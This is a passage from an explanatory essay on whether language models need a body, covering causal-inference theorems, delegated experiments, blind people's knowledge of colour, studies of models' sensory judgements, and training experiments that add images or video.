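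Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that act over many steps. They present it as an answer to Brooks's idea that an agent can use the world as its own best model. Suppose that a robot's gripper sometimes slips, and someone offers the robot a choice of two goals: that the grip holds at most 30 times in the next 50 attempts, or that it holds more than 30 times. A competent robot will pursue the likelier goal. Repeating the offer with other thresholds reveals how often the grip holds, even if the robot has no explicit record of this. If P is the true probability of some result of an action, n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and δ is its failure rate compared with a perfect agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most:

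√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a result that occurs half the time and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.01 when n is 5,001. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need such a model, which may be why simple reactive robots did so well. The original proof assumed an agent that sees everything and never acts at random, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions.

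Richens and colleagues also point out that adapting to new surroundings takes more causal knowledge than taking on new goals. For example, an agent may know that pressing a button turns on a lamp and rings a bell. It can then achieve any goal that involves the lamp and the bell without knowing whether the lamp triggers the bell. But if somebody removes the bulb, the agent needs to know this to predict whether the button will still ring the bell.

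These theorems describe what an agent must know, however it learned it. The only restriction on the source is that the training data must contain enough information to determine the causal structure. For a language model, the question is therefore whether text contains that information.

### Learning to experiment by reading

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal inference, argued in 2018 that a system that only fits observed data can learn only associations, however sophisticated its training, and can't reason about actions or experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that data received passively can come from someone else's experiments. If someone tosses the coins, counts the flasks and publishes the two figures of 60%, a reader who took no part in the experiment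 learns P(Y | do(X)). The internet contains many such reports, including scientific papers and posts by programmers who changed one line of code and described what happened.

Text still covers only the interventions that somebody made and wrote about, and it mixes them with claims based on records like the laboratory's. Reading also can't settle a question about a new system that nobody has experimented on. But a reader might learn *how* to experiment and then do so, a possibility Lampinen and colleagues tested.

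They built simulated systems of five variables, A to E, and changed the causal links between them in every episode. The agent had five turns to set variables to 4 or −4 and see what happened, and then had to make one named variable as large as possible. It trained without acting itself, by learning to predict the actions of an expert program that intervened on each variable in turn and then chose the best action. The training examples drew on 1,277 possible causal structures, and D never affected E in any of them, even indirectly. In the tests, E depended mainly on D or on a chain of causes that ran through D.

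The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best action significantly more often than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value or following the strongest correlation. So it had learned to draw conclusions from its own experiments, including one that had never been true in training. It did much worse when the researchers removed the five experimental turns or only let it watch the variables change. In another version, only five of ten variables mattered in each episode, and the agent learned to experiment on just those five, even when it had never seen that combination before.

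Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Given descriptions of three objects, the model had to change one and choose it to discover whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples covering two of these features, and the answer in the test was always the third. The model succeeded when the examples included explanations or written reasoning, and most reliably with both. The researchers also helped it by picking the best of ten possible prompts and making the expert in the examples try the features in a fixed order.

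This is good evidence that an agent can learn to experiment without running any experiments during training. It also fits the theory, because the agent had to be able to intervene once it met a new system. But the systems were small, and the agent knew which variables existed, had a separate action for each possible intervention and had learned from flawless demonstrations. Lampinen and colleagues still expect agents that train by acting to develop more robust strategies.

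Later work supports the idea that prediction can produce causal knowledge. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) trained a network of the same type as a language model on descriptions of simple causal systems. For some systems, the training data included the results of interventions but no counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. The network still answered counterfactual questions about those systems. They also decoded a causal model from the network's internal activity, and when they altered this model, the network's answers changed as predicted.

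Text may also suggest which experiments to try first. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) starts from a small language model because its training text is full of causal claims, then trains it further to propose interventions on a particular system. But a model can state that metal expands when heated just because it has read so, without being able to discover it. Shen (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, removed that advantage by testing models on simulated systems whose variables had no meaningful names. Of the errors Shen could attribute, 94.4% in linear systems and 84.5% in nonlinear systems came from designing the experiments rather than interpreting the results. A body would not have prevented these errors, because carrying out an experiment in a simulation takes no manual skill.

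### Whose hands did the work

The case against needing a body follows from the flask example. Suppose that a language model replaces the coin toss by generating a random list of flasks to shake, and technicians shake those flasks and report the yields. Their skill still affects the yield, but it no longer affects which flasks get shaken, and the comparison requires nothing more. P(Y | do(X)) has no term for who shakes the flask. Likewise, Eberhardt and colleagues represent an experiment as a choice of variables to randomise, followed by a truthful reply about the resulting statistics. On this view, causal inference needs control over the choice and a true report of the outcome, regardless of who carries out the experiment.

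Scientists already let other people act for them. The statistician who designs a drug trial doesn't take the drug and usually doesn't give it to the patients. Having someone else act can even help, because an experimenter who hopes that shaking works may handle the shaken flasks more carefully. For the same reason, many trials don't tell the people treating the patients which treatment each patient is getting. Ma and Narayanan argue that learning about causes requires interaction but not a body, and the theory supports them as long as the interaction can go through someone else, such as their cooperative human.

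*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate choosing a test from carrying it out. In a puzzle on a web page, 306 adults tried to identify which of four objects switched on a machine when placed on it. One group chose their own tests and saw the results. A second group watched the tests and results of someone in the first group. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests. Under the harder rule, where the machine needed all of the right objects at once, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of the watchers and 12% of those who saw results from someone else's tests.

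Nobody in the study touched an object. The people who chose their own tests clicked to select them, and software ran them. They did better than the watchers, who saw the same evidence, and Samiei and colleagues think this is because they could test their own ideas. The third group did badly because its members chose tests but never learned the results. Both findings fit the view that control over the tests and a true report of the results are what matter. Samiei and colleagues also gave the puzzle to six language models. Under the harder rule, GPT-5 found both the rule and the objects in 22 of 24 trials, and the weakest model did so once. Of the 51 people who chose their own tests, 34 found both.

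Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, assumes this way of working in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The "powerful AI" he defines there, repeating his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It has no body, but it can do whatever a person can do from a computer, including ordering materials, giving people directions and directing experiments. It can also control existing robots and laboratory equipment, and might design its own. Amodei doubts that control requires physical presence, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

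His description is a definition, so it can't be evidence that such a system would work well. But he does say that the system might think 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and still have to wait for the physical world. If an experiment takes an hour to plan and a day to incubate, a model that plans 100 times faster cuts the total from 25 hours to slightly over 24, and a body would not make the cells grow any faster.

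### What delegation can cost

Delegation works only if people do what the model asked and report what happened, and they may do neither. Misread instructions are especially hard to detect. If a model asks for a 2% solution by weight and the technician makes every batch 2% by volume, the experiment may run smoothly but test the wrong concentration. Repeating it won't reveal the mistake, because every batch is made the same way.

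Skipped steps weaken an experiment more predictably. Suppose people carry out a fraction c of the treatments a model assigns and skip the rest at random, leaving the skipped flasks the same as controls. The measured effect shrinks to c times the true effect. The number of flasks needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of the effect's size, so the experiment needs about 1/c² times as many. If c is 0.7, it needs about twice as many.

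For example, shaking might raise the share of high yields in another reaction from 40% to 60%. An experiment with the usual 80% chance of detecting that effect, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, needs about 95 flasks in each group. If technicians skip three shakes in ten, the share in the treated group reaches only 54%, and the experiment needs about 196 flasks per group. Skipping one in ten would increase the sample by 23%, and skipping half would quadruple it. If c is known, a model can estimate the true effect by dividing the measured one by c, but this also magnifies the uncertainty, so it doesn't reduce the number of flasks needed.

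Sorting the flasks by whether people actually shook them, rather than by the coin toss, can bring back the original mistake. In the laboratory where shaking does nothing, suppose that skilled technicians obey every coin toss while the others skip half of their assigned shakes. The flasks that people actually shook then have a high yield 70% of the time, compared with 54% for the rest. Comparing the flasks by coin toss gives the correct answer, 60% for both groups. This is why people who run medical trials usually compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, and accept the diluted effect.

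A body is one way to raise c, but a camera or a shaker that logs its own movements would be cheaper. Either would show which shakes didn't happen, so the model could have them repeated. A robot also drops things and misses steps, so it helps only if it is more reliable than the available people. Trials can measure how often people make mistakes when a model directs them.

False reports weaken the evidence too. The updating rule that Roy and Parbhoo apply to a model's answers also works for a technician's reports. A yes-or-no report that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds between two explanations by nine, while one that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by only 1.5. It takes six agreeing reports of the second kind to outweigh one of the first. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they aren't if the technician misreads the same dial every time.

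Delay matters most when each experiment depends on the last. If every reply takes a day, ten experiments in sequence take ten days, however fast the model is. A design that repeatedly splits the variables in half avoids most of this delay, because the model can write out all the splits in advance and people can run them in parallel. Running experiments in parallel doesn't help when a liquid starts to foam and someone has to turn down the heat within seconds. The model then has to delegate that decision as well, by telling people in advance what to do if foam appears.

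The hardest loss to repair is the detail that nobody reports. If Alexander Fleming had asked an assistant in 1928 only to count bacterial colonies, the assistant might have thrown out the mouldy dish that led to penicillin. Causal theory helps little here because it starts from a list of variables and doesn't explain how to choose them. Randomising the shaking protects the comparison from differences in skill that nobody has considered, but a model told only "60% and 60%" wouldn't learn that skill triples the chance of a high yield. Someone at the bench, or a model with a camera, might notice that some technicians pour differently. A model that receives only the yields would have to think to ask who handled each flask.

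## What blind people and language models know about the sensory world

A language model has learned how things look, sound and feel mainly from what people have written about them. People blind from birth also learn about colour mainly from what others say and write, because no other sense detects it. Their knowledge gives some idea of how much language can convey about a sense that the learner lacks.

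### What people blind from birth know about colour

Blind children seem to understand that colour words describe how things look, although the philosopher John Locke supposed that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow and still think the word described their texture. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) describes research from 1985 on a blind four-year-old called Kelli, who already knew that physical objects have colours and that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. Blind adults also know that orange is closer to red than to blue.

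Blind people know less about the colours of particular things. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers counted how many people in each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then compared the two groups. A correlation of 1 would mean that the groups ranked the pairs identically, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. Sighted people consistently made piles of white, pink, grey or black-and-white animals, and the blind group didn't.

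If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which was the easiest of the three features to describe. Sighted people largely agreed on the words for their colour piles, while their descriptions of shape varied much more. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people instead mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. The blind group treated bats as having the texture of mammals and the shape of birds, for example. Knowing that an animal is a bird helps someone infer its shape and feathers, but not whether it is white like a swan or pink like a flamingo.

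Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) drew a blunter conclusion in their reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. But Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 gives "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, so text does seem to contain the information. Models need a great deal of text to learn it, though. Smaller models sometimes give "green" for bananas, because people mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual. A person would need about 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text, which is far more language than anyone encounters in a lifetime.

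Blind people do much better on questions about colour when they can reason from why an object has its colour. In one study that Hauptman and colleagues cite, only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all of the sighted participants did. The National Eye Institute (2021) reported that later work by Bedny's group found that people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. They also know that two cars are less likely to match than two stop signs. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, adds that their inferences about the colours of completely new objects closely resemble those of sighted people.

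Hauptman and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning by asking 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours various man-made objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, and having many colours was useful for only one object in each pair. One pair was a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and another was fruit candies and mild painkillers. Blind and sighted people both estimated more colours for the objects where having many was useful, by about the same margin. On average, a blind participant's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with those of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.72 for a sighted participant's. Blind people tended to explain their answers by what the maker wanted (colours "grab a kid's attention"), while sighted people tended to cite the books they owned.

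GPT-4 did the same task, and its estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. Its explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", a phrase it must have picked up from people who can see. The differences it gave within the pairs correlated with those of blind people (0.6) but not significantly with those of sighted people (0.23). With only 30 pairs, this is weak support for the idea that the reasons for colours are easier to learn from language than the colours themselves.

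### Other senses, and what brain scans add

These studies show that people can learn a good deal about the visible world without sight. They don't show whether people could do so without a body, because every blind participant had one. A blind person can hold, peel and taste a banana, and can ask a sighted friend about that particular banana. Blind people can sometimes even measure an animal's size with their hands, though sighted people usually learn it by looking.

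The pattern of errors suggests that touch matters. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people acted out words without speaking. Blind people gestured as often as sighted people for objects people can handle, but less often for animals and for objects they can't. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a similar limit in the study by Kim and colleagues. Blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears, which few people have touched, to be larger than cows.

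Comparing language models with blind people could mislead in either direction. Blind people may understand some things about sight only because they touch objects or live among other people, and a language model does neither. They may fail to understand other things because they have heard too few sentences, which is hardly a problem for a language model. Chalmers guesses that a human born without any senses would never learn to think, which suggests that blind people may rely heavily on their remaining senses, but nobody can run the experiment to test his guess.

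Brain imaging suggests that people can hold similar knowledge in different forms. According to the review *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, the visual cortex encodes which colours resemble each other in sighted people, while areas of the temporal lobe associated with language do so in blind people. *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* (Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports brain scans of blind people as they processed "red" and "rainbow", compared with "rain", which they can feel, "cup", which they can hold, and "justice", which nobody can perceive. Activity in the anterior (front) temporal lobe varied with whether participants could perceive what the word referred to.

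Some of the brain's specialisation for concepts develops with or without sight. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, also from Bedny's group, found that blind people's brains still have areas that respond in a specialised way to living things, although blind and sighted people differ in how similar they judge one bird to be to another. Sighted people may also rely on language more than the word "visual" suggests. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* concludes that even the visual cortex needs a connection with the language system to represent knowledge about objects.

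When a sighted person reads "red", a colour area in the brain can become active. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* points out that this activity might be necessary for understanding the word, helpful but not necessary, or a side effect. Blind people's knowledge of colour suggests that visual activity isn't necessary, at least for knowing which colours are alike. But in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision has adapted to respond to language, so they may learn more from sentences than sighted people do.

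### What models recover from text

Unlike blind people, text-trained models have no other senses to draw on. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Raja Marjieh and colleagues had GPT models rate how similar pairs of colours, tones and other stimuli were, from written descriptions alone. The ratings reproduced the colour wheel, in which violet leads back to red. They also reproduced the spiral that describes how people hear pitch, in which notes an octave apart lie close together although their frequencies are far apart. Blind people also know something of the colour wheel, but the models lacked hearing as well as sight.

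In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of places and recorded the models' internal activity. They then fitted a linear formula that converted this activity into latitude and longitude. The formula also gave good estimates for places they hadn't used to fit it, so the models had learned something like a map.

Such results show that a model can contain information about a world it has never perceived. They are good evidence against the claim that text contains only patterns of words. But decoding a map from a model doesn't show that the model uses the map, and it doesn't settle whether the model's "Paris" refers to Paris. Coelho Mollo and Millière would judge reference by the representation's causal history and what training selected it to do, and the map's accuracy is evidence of neither. An accurate map doesn't require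 sensory experience either. Mary, the scientist the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined in a black-and-white room, could draw a perfect colour wheel without ever having seen colour.

A model can also have information that doesn't shape what it does. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models on abstract concepts, which people often explain through feelings, bodily states and social situations. The models could recover these associations when asked to rate them. But when they freely listed a concept's properties, as people had done in earlier psychology experiments, they used the associations differently from people, and the difference was large and consistent. Ratings alone may therefore lead researchers to overestimate how similar models and people are.

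### Ratings of thousands of words

The most detailed comparison of this kind, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), used ratings of about 4,442 English words by people and models. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, didn't involve a particular sense or movement. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, such as how much they experience "flower" by smelling. The other five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body.

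The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. At first they kept replying that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience".

The models agreed with people best on the general scales, less well on the senses and least well on movement. Xu and colleagues used people's agreement with each other as a benchmark, since people's ratings also differ. Four models and seven general scales gave 28 comparisons, and in 16 of them the model agreed with a person about as well as another person did. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and GPT-4 accounted for all six of those matches.

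*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports correlations for the two OpenAI models. GPT-4's median correlation with people was 0.77 on the general scales and 0.57 on the senses and movement combined, compared with 0.64 and 0.35 for GPT-3.5. On how much people use their feet and legs, the correlation rose from 0.38 for GPT-3.5 to 0.58 for GPT-4, so one generation of models closed a good part of the gap without gaining a body.

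Xu and colleagues suggest that the poor results on movement may arise because people write less about how they move, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Only the second explanation would be a reason to build a robot, and the ratings can't distinguish between them. The task also measures whether a model knows what people report about their experience. A person with no sense of smell could give "flower" a high rating for smell because everyone knows that people smell flowers. A model that scores badly is therefore missing something that people could have told it.

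Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closely related to sight, and that Gemini improved on PaLM in the same way, though less clearly. On the sight scale, the correlation with people was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. They attribute this pattern to training on images. However, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI hasn't published the details. Hauptman and colleagues used a GPT-4 version from about the same time and described it as trained only on text. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4, so images may not be what made the difference.

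### Whether models with vision know more

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*. Their 30 models included several pairs, each consisting of a text model and a version of it that developers had trained further to accept images, so the two shared most of their training. All the questions were written, so the text models could attempt them too.

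One test used 349 sets of three words, such as "small", "little" and "big". The researchers checked whether a model's internal vector for "small" was closer to the one for "little" than to the one for "big". Most models were right between 50% and 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, a text model from 2018, did best. Many of the errors came from spelling or word frequency. For example, some models put "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened".

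The other test had 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. Some were easy for anyone who had cooked, such as whether frying or steaming fish is louder. Others required imagining a change, such as what shape results from folding a rectangle. In four matched pairs of models, the one with vision scored 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points higher than the text-only one, a difference Yang and colleagues don't consider a clear advantage. The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, and seven graduate students averaged 86%.

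On questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 92% and the students got 88%. On the visual questions, it got 60% and they got 85%. So the model did worse on vision, the one sense its developers had tried to give it, than on the senses for which it had no input. If missing senses were the main problem, it should have done better on vision than on the others.

On the visual questions, the models mostly had trouble with shapes, symbols and body positions, where they had to work out the result of a rotation or movement. Asked how the distance between the knee and the hip changes when someone whips their leg, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that it decreases because the leg bends. But the thigh bone connects the two joints, so the distance stays the same. Someone who has kicked a ball might feel this, but a reader could also work it out from an anatomy book.

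Further training on questions of this sort raised GPT-4o Mini's score from 58% to 79%, but didn't significantly improve smaller Qwen models. The extra training was in text, so text could supply much of what GPT-4o Mini had lacked. The model may also have learned the style of the questions, because the training and test questions came from the same set. On the three hardest visual categories it still averaged 67%, compared with 91% for the students.

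The two studies contradict each other less directly than their conclusions do, because Xu and colleagues asked which senses people associate with a word, while Yang and colleagues mostly asked for comparisons and transformations. Yang's matched pairs are better evidence about the effect of adding images, but only about adding them to a finished text model. Marjieh and colleagues had also found that training on images didn't necessarily make GPT-4 better on colour. To find out whether a *body* adds anything, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models with and without one, rather than only test finished models.

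### The nail in the wall

Psychologists use an experiment meant to detect the role of the senses in understanding language. Participants read a sentence such as "He hammered the nail into the wall", then see a picture of an object and say whether the sentence mentioned it. People respond faster to a picture of a horizontal nail than to one of a vertical nail, even though the sentence didn't mention the nail's direction. Many researchers explain this by embodied simulation, the idea that understanding a sentence means partly re-creating the sights, sounds and movements it describes.

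In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) tried the same materials on ImageBind, a model that converts text, pictures and sounds into vectors that can be compared with each other. If the model represented the implied detail, the sentence's vector should be closer to that of the matching picture or sound than to that of a mismatched one. It was closer for shape (an eagle in a nest has folded wings) and colour (coffee with milk is brown), but not for the direction of an object, its apparent size or the volume of a sound.

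The researchers then looked for the step that failed. ImageBind could match "the nail is horizontal" with a picture of a horizontal nail, but it didn't infer from "into the wall" that the nail was horizontal. With size and volume, it failed at both steps. GPT-2, a text-only model of similar size, wasn't sensitive to any of the implied details, which is some evidence that training on pictures helped.

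People in the original experiments responded about 47 milliseconds faster when the picture matched what they had read. ImageBind's similarity scores predicted some of the variation in their response times, but the effect of matching remained after Jones and colleagues took those scores into account, so ImageBind reproduced only part of what people do when they read these sentences.

This result poses a problem for both sides. A model with no body showed two of the five effects, so those two alone can't prove that a reader is simulating bodily experience. But the model missed the effects that depend most on the observer's position, such as how large a bottle looks from across a room, and those are the ones we would expect a creature with a position in space to notice. ImageBind and GPT-2 are also small by current standards. The experiment compared their internal vectors, and a 2026 model that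 can explain in words which way the nail points might still lack people's automatic response.

### What still goes wrong in late 2026

By November 2026, the best models could answer most simple questions about pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, 58% of which included an image. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Individual people, without tools, answered 91% correctly on the 136 original questions, which the researchers had used to make the rest.

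The researchers chose questions that at least one model had failed, and dropped those that fewer than three of four people could solve. The test can therefore reveal weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Another AI model attributed about 73% of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception, and a second one that checked its work arrived at 72%. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

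More reasoning did little to fix errors on vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its reliability fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks. They counted a model as reliable on a group of four similar questions only if it got every one right four times in a row. A model can use extra reasoning to recheck a sum, but not to recover a detail it missed in the image.

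Other tests from the same months had similar results. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53% to visual perception and 5% to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed all three attempts at 62% of the counting questions, although the researchers tested the stronger GPT-6 Astra only afterwards. But models are no longer consistently weak at spatial judgement in general. In *FlowBench* (2026), which asks how objects in a scene are arranged after a movement, GPT-6 Astra scored 86% on questions about which objects lie within a certain distance, and people scored 71%. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions.

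These failures are different from the ones Locke had in mind. The models have the concepts of keys and counting, and they have the picture, but they misinterpret it. A robot that used the same model to interpret its camera images would misinterpret the scene too, so a body wouldn't automatically remove the problem and could make its consequences worse.

A body might help with one type of error. In 16% of the cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, something in the picture was partly hidden, such as keys bunched on a ring. A person holding the ring would spread the keys out, and a robot could do the same or move its camera. But people answered these questions from the same still pictures, so the pictures contained enough information for a better observer.

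In experiments, the errors matter most when the result is an image. Colonies on a culture dish, for example, are hard for models to count because they are numerous and often overlap. If a model misread one image in 50, and its errors were independent, it would make at least one mistake in about 28% of experiments with 16 images. An instrument that outputs a number avoids this problem, and so does an assistant who counts the colonies and types in the total.

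## Training experiments that add images, movement or robot data

Researchers can find out what a learner gains from one kind of experience by changing only that experience. Held and Hein did this in their 1963 carousel experiment with kittens, which they raised in darkness and brought into the light in pairs for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair controlled its own movement by walking, while the other rode in a small gondola that a linkage moved in step with the first.

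Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and a drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, while those that had been carried showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. In 1970, Hein and colleagues followed up by letting kittens see with one eye while walking and with the other while being carried. These kittens later passed the tests when using the eye they had walked with, but failed when using the other. A general reluctance to move can't explain that result, because the same kitten both passed and failed.

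Other researchers had trouble repeating the carousel result. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the passive kittens had been bored. They let some kittens that couldn't walk around watch toy cars race on a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to recognise the drop, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing interesting to watch did not. So walking may matter partly because it gives an animal a reason to look where it is going.

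Held and Hein's kitten carousel is still a useful model for experiments on machines. If a language model improves when engineers connect it to a robot, the improvement may come from more data of any kind, from a new sense, or from control over its own actions. The two kittens had the same sense and much the same visual data, so the difference between them came from control, or from something that accompanies control, such as attention. Most experiments on language models hold much less constant than the carousel did.

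### Learning words as a passenger

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. One part of the network converted frames into vectors, and another converted utterances. Training made the vectors of a frame and an utterance more similar if they came from the same moment and less similar if they came from different moments.

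The researchers then gave the network a word and four frames from the child's recordings, and tested whether it could choose the frame that matched the word. It was right 61.6% of the time on 22 common words, compared with 25% for guessing. A second network, trained on the same frames and utterances but with the pairings shuffled, scored 26.7%. This showed that the network needed words paired with images of what they described, not just more data. The original network scored 34.7% on photographs of 64 kinds of object against a white background, which looked quite unlike the child's home.

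The network learned to connect the word "hand" with sand, because adults mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand. This is the same mistake as crediting shaking for a high yield when skilled technicians do most of the shaking. A child could hold up a hand indoors and see what people call it, but the network, like the passive kitten in Held and Hein's experiment, could not arrange a better example. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that it learned passively, and that it probably benefited from the child's own choices about where to look and what to pick up.

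The result holds for more than one child. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, trained separate networks on recordings from three children and tested each on 41 words. The best scores for the three children were 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score came from a child whose recordings often captured the parents discussing things that weren't in view. For the original child, about 3.5 times as much data raised accuracy on the 22 words by only six points, from 57% to 63%.

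*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reported a much worse result on a harder test. The researchers trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of video from children's head cameras, then tested them on common words, rare words and grammar. The models scored 53.6% and 50.5%, where guessing would score 50%. The same designs scored 66.5% and 61.9% after training on a similar number of captioned pictures, but no better than chance when the researchers shuffled all the captions.

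The difference comes mainly from how well the words match what is in view. On a scale from 0 to 1, Lin and colleagues measured a match of 0.92 for the captioned pictures and 0.01 for the children's video. People around a toddler say "don't touch that" or talk about dinner instead of describing what the child is looking at. Infants learn from this anyway, and Lin and colleagues suggest that machines might need to follow gaze and pointing, remember what happened a minute ago, or connect words to actions and their effects. Only the last calls for anything like a body, and the experiment didn't test any of them.

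### Whether images still help when there is plenty of text

All these networks learned to match words with pictures. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) tested whether pictures also improve a model's knowledge of language when no picture is present. In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, they trained some models on image captions alone and others on the images with either the same captions or the captions' individual words. The training sets ranged from about 100,000 to 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

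With little training data, images helped models judge which words are related and predict simple facts, such as elephants being large. By 50 million tokens, models trained only on captions did as well or better on both tests. That isn't much text, since a child may hear up to 60 million words by age five. Images helped most when they were paired with single words. Models that got pictures with whole captions did little or no better than models that got only the captions, apparently because the surrounding words already supplied much of what the models could learn from the pictures.

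Part of the problem was the training method. In *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling* (Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas, 2024), the same researchers matched images against the first layer of the network, where each word's vector has not yet absorbed much of its context. With this method, the advantage on those two tests lasted up to the largest dataset they tried. Perplexity, roughly the number of words a model's prediction is split between, also fell by about 5% on ordinary text. But these experiments used at most 15 million tokens of ordinary text.

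Other attempts at this scale had less success. BabyLM is an annual contest to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters, and in 2024 the organisers added a track for models that also learn from images. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), no entry in that track beat the organisers' own baseline models. The organisers later merged the track into the main ones because it attracted too few entries and none had outperformed the baselines, according to the call for the 2026 contest, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026).

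Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, made a smaller change, to the vector a language model starts with for each word. These vectors are normally random. Bylinina computed many of them from pictures of what the words name, then trained the model on text alone. The model's grammar didn't improve, but its knowledge of objects' properties improved in all nine versions of the experiment, by an average of 1.3 percentage points. On a test with pairs of true and false sentences, such as "a cucumber is green" and "a dune is green", the gain was two to three points.

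Words with pictures also tend to be common words, and when Bylinina compared words of similar frequency, those with pictures gained no more than those without. The gains therefore don't show that the pictures taught the model what cucumbers look like. The starting vectors clearly changed something, since the text and the training procedure were identical, but it is unclear what.

Modern models train on thousands of times more text than the 2023 study used. Two experiments from 2026 used 250 billion tokens of text, 5,000 times the 2023 study's largest dataset. The earlier one, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), kept that text fixed and added various amounts of material that combined images and writing. Average scores on 16 tests of text ability stayed about the same, while spatial reasoning from written descriptions improved. That improvement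 could have come from either the images or the added writing.

The same group then removed that ambiguity by training pairs of models on the same text in the same order (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *More Than Seeing*). One model in each pair received the images, and the other received meaningless filler of the same length instead. They did this at six model sizes, the largest of which used three billion parameters per token.

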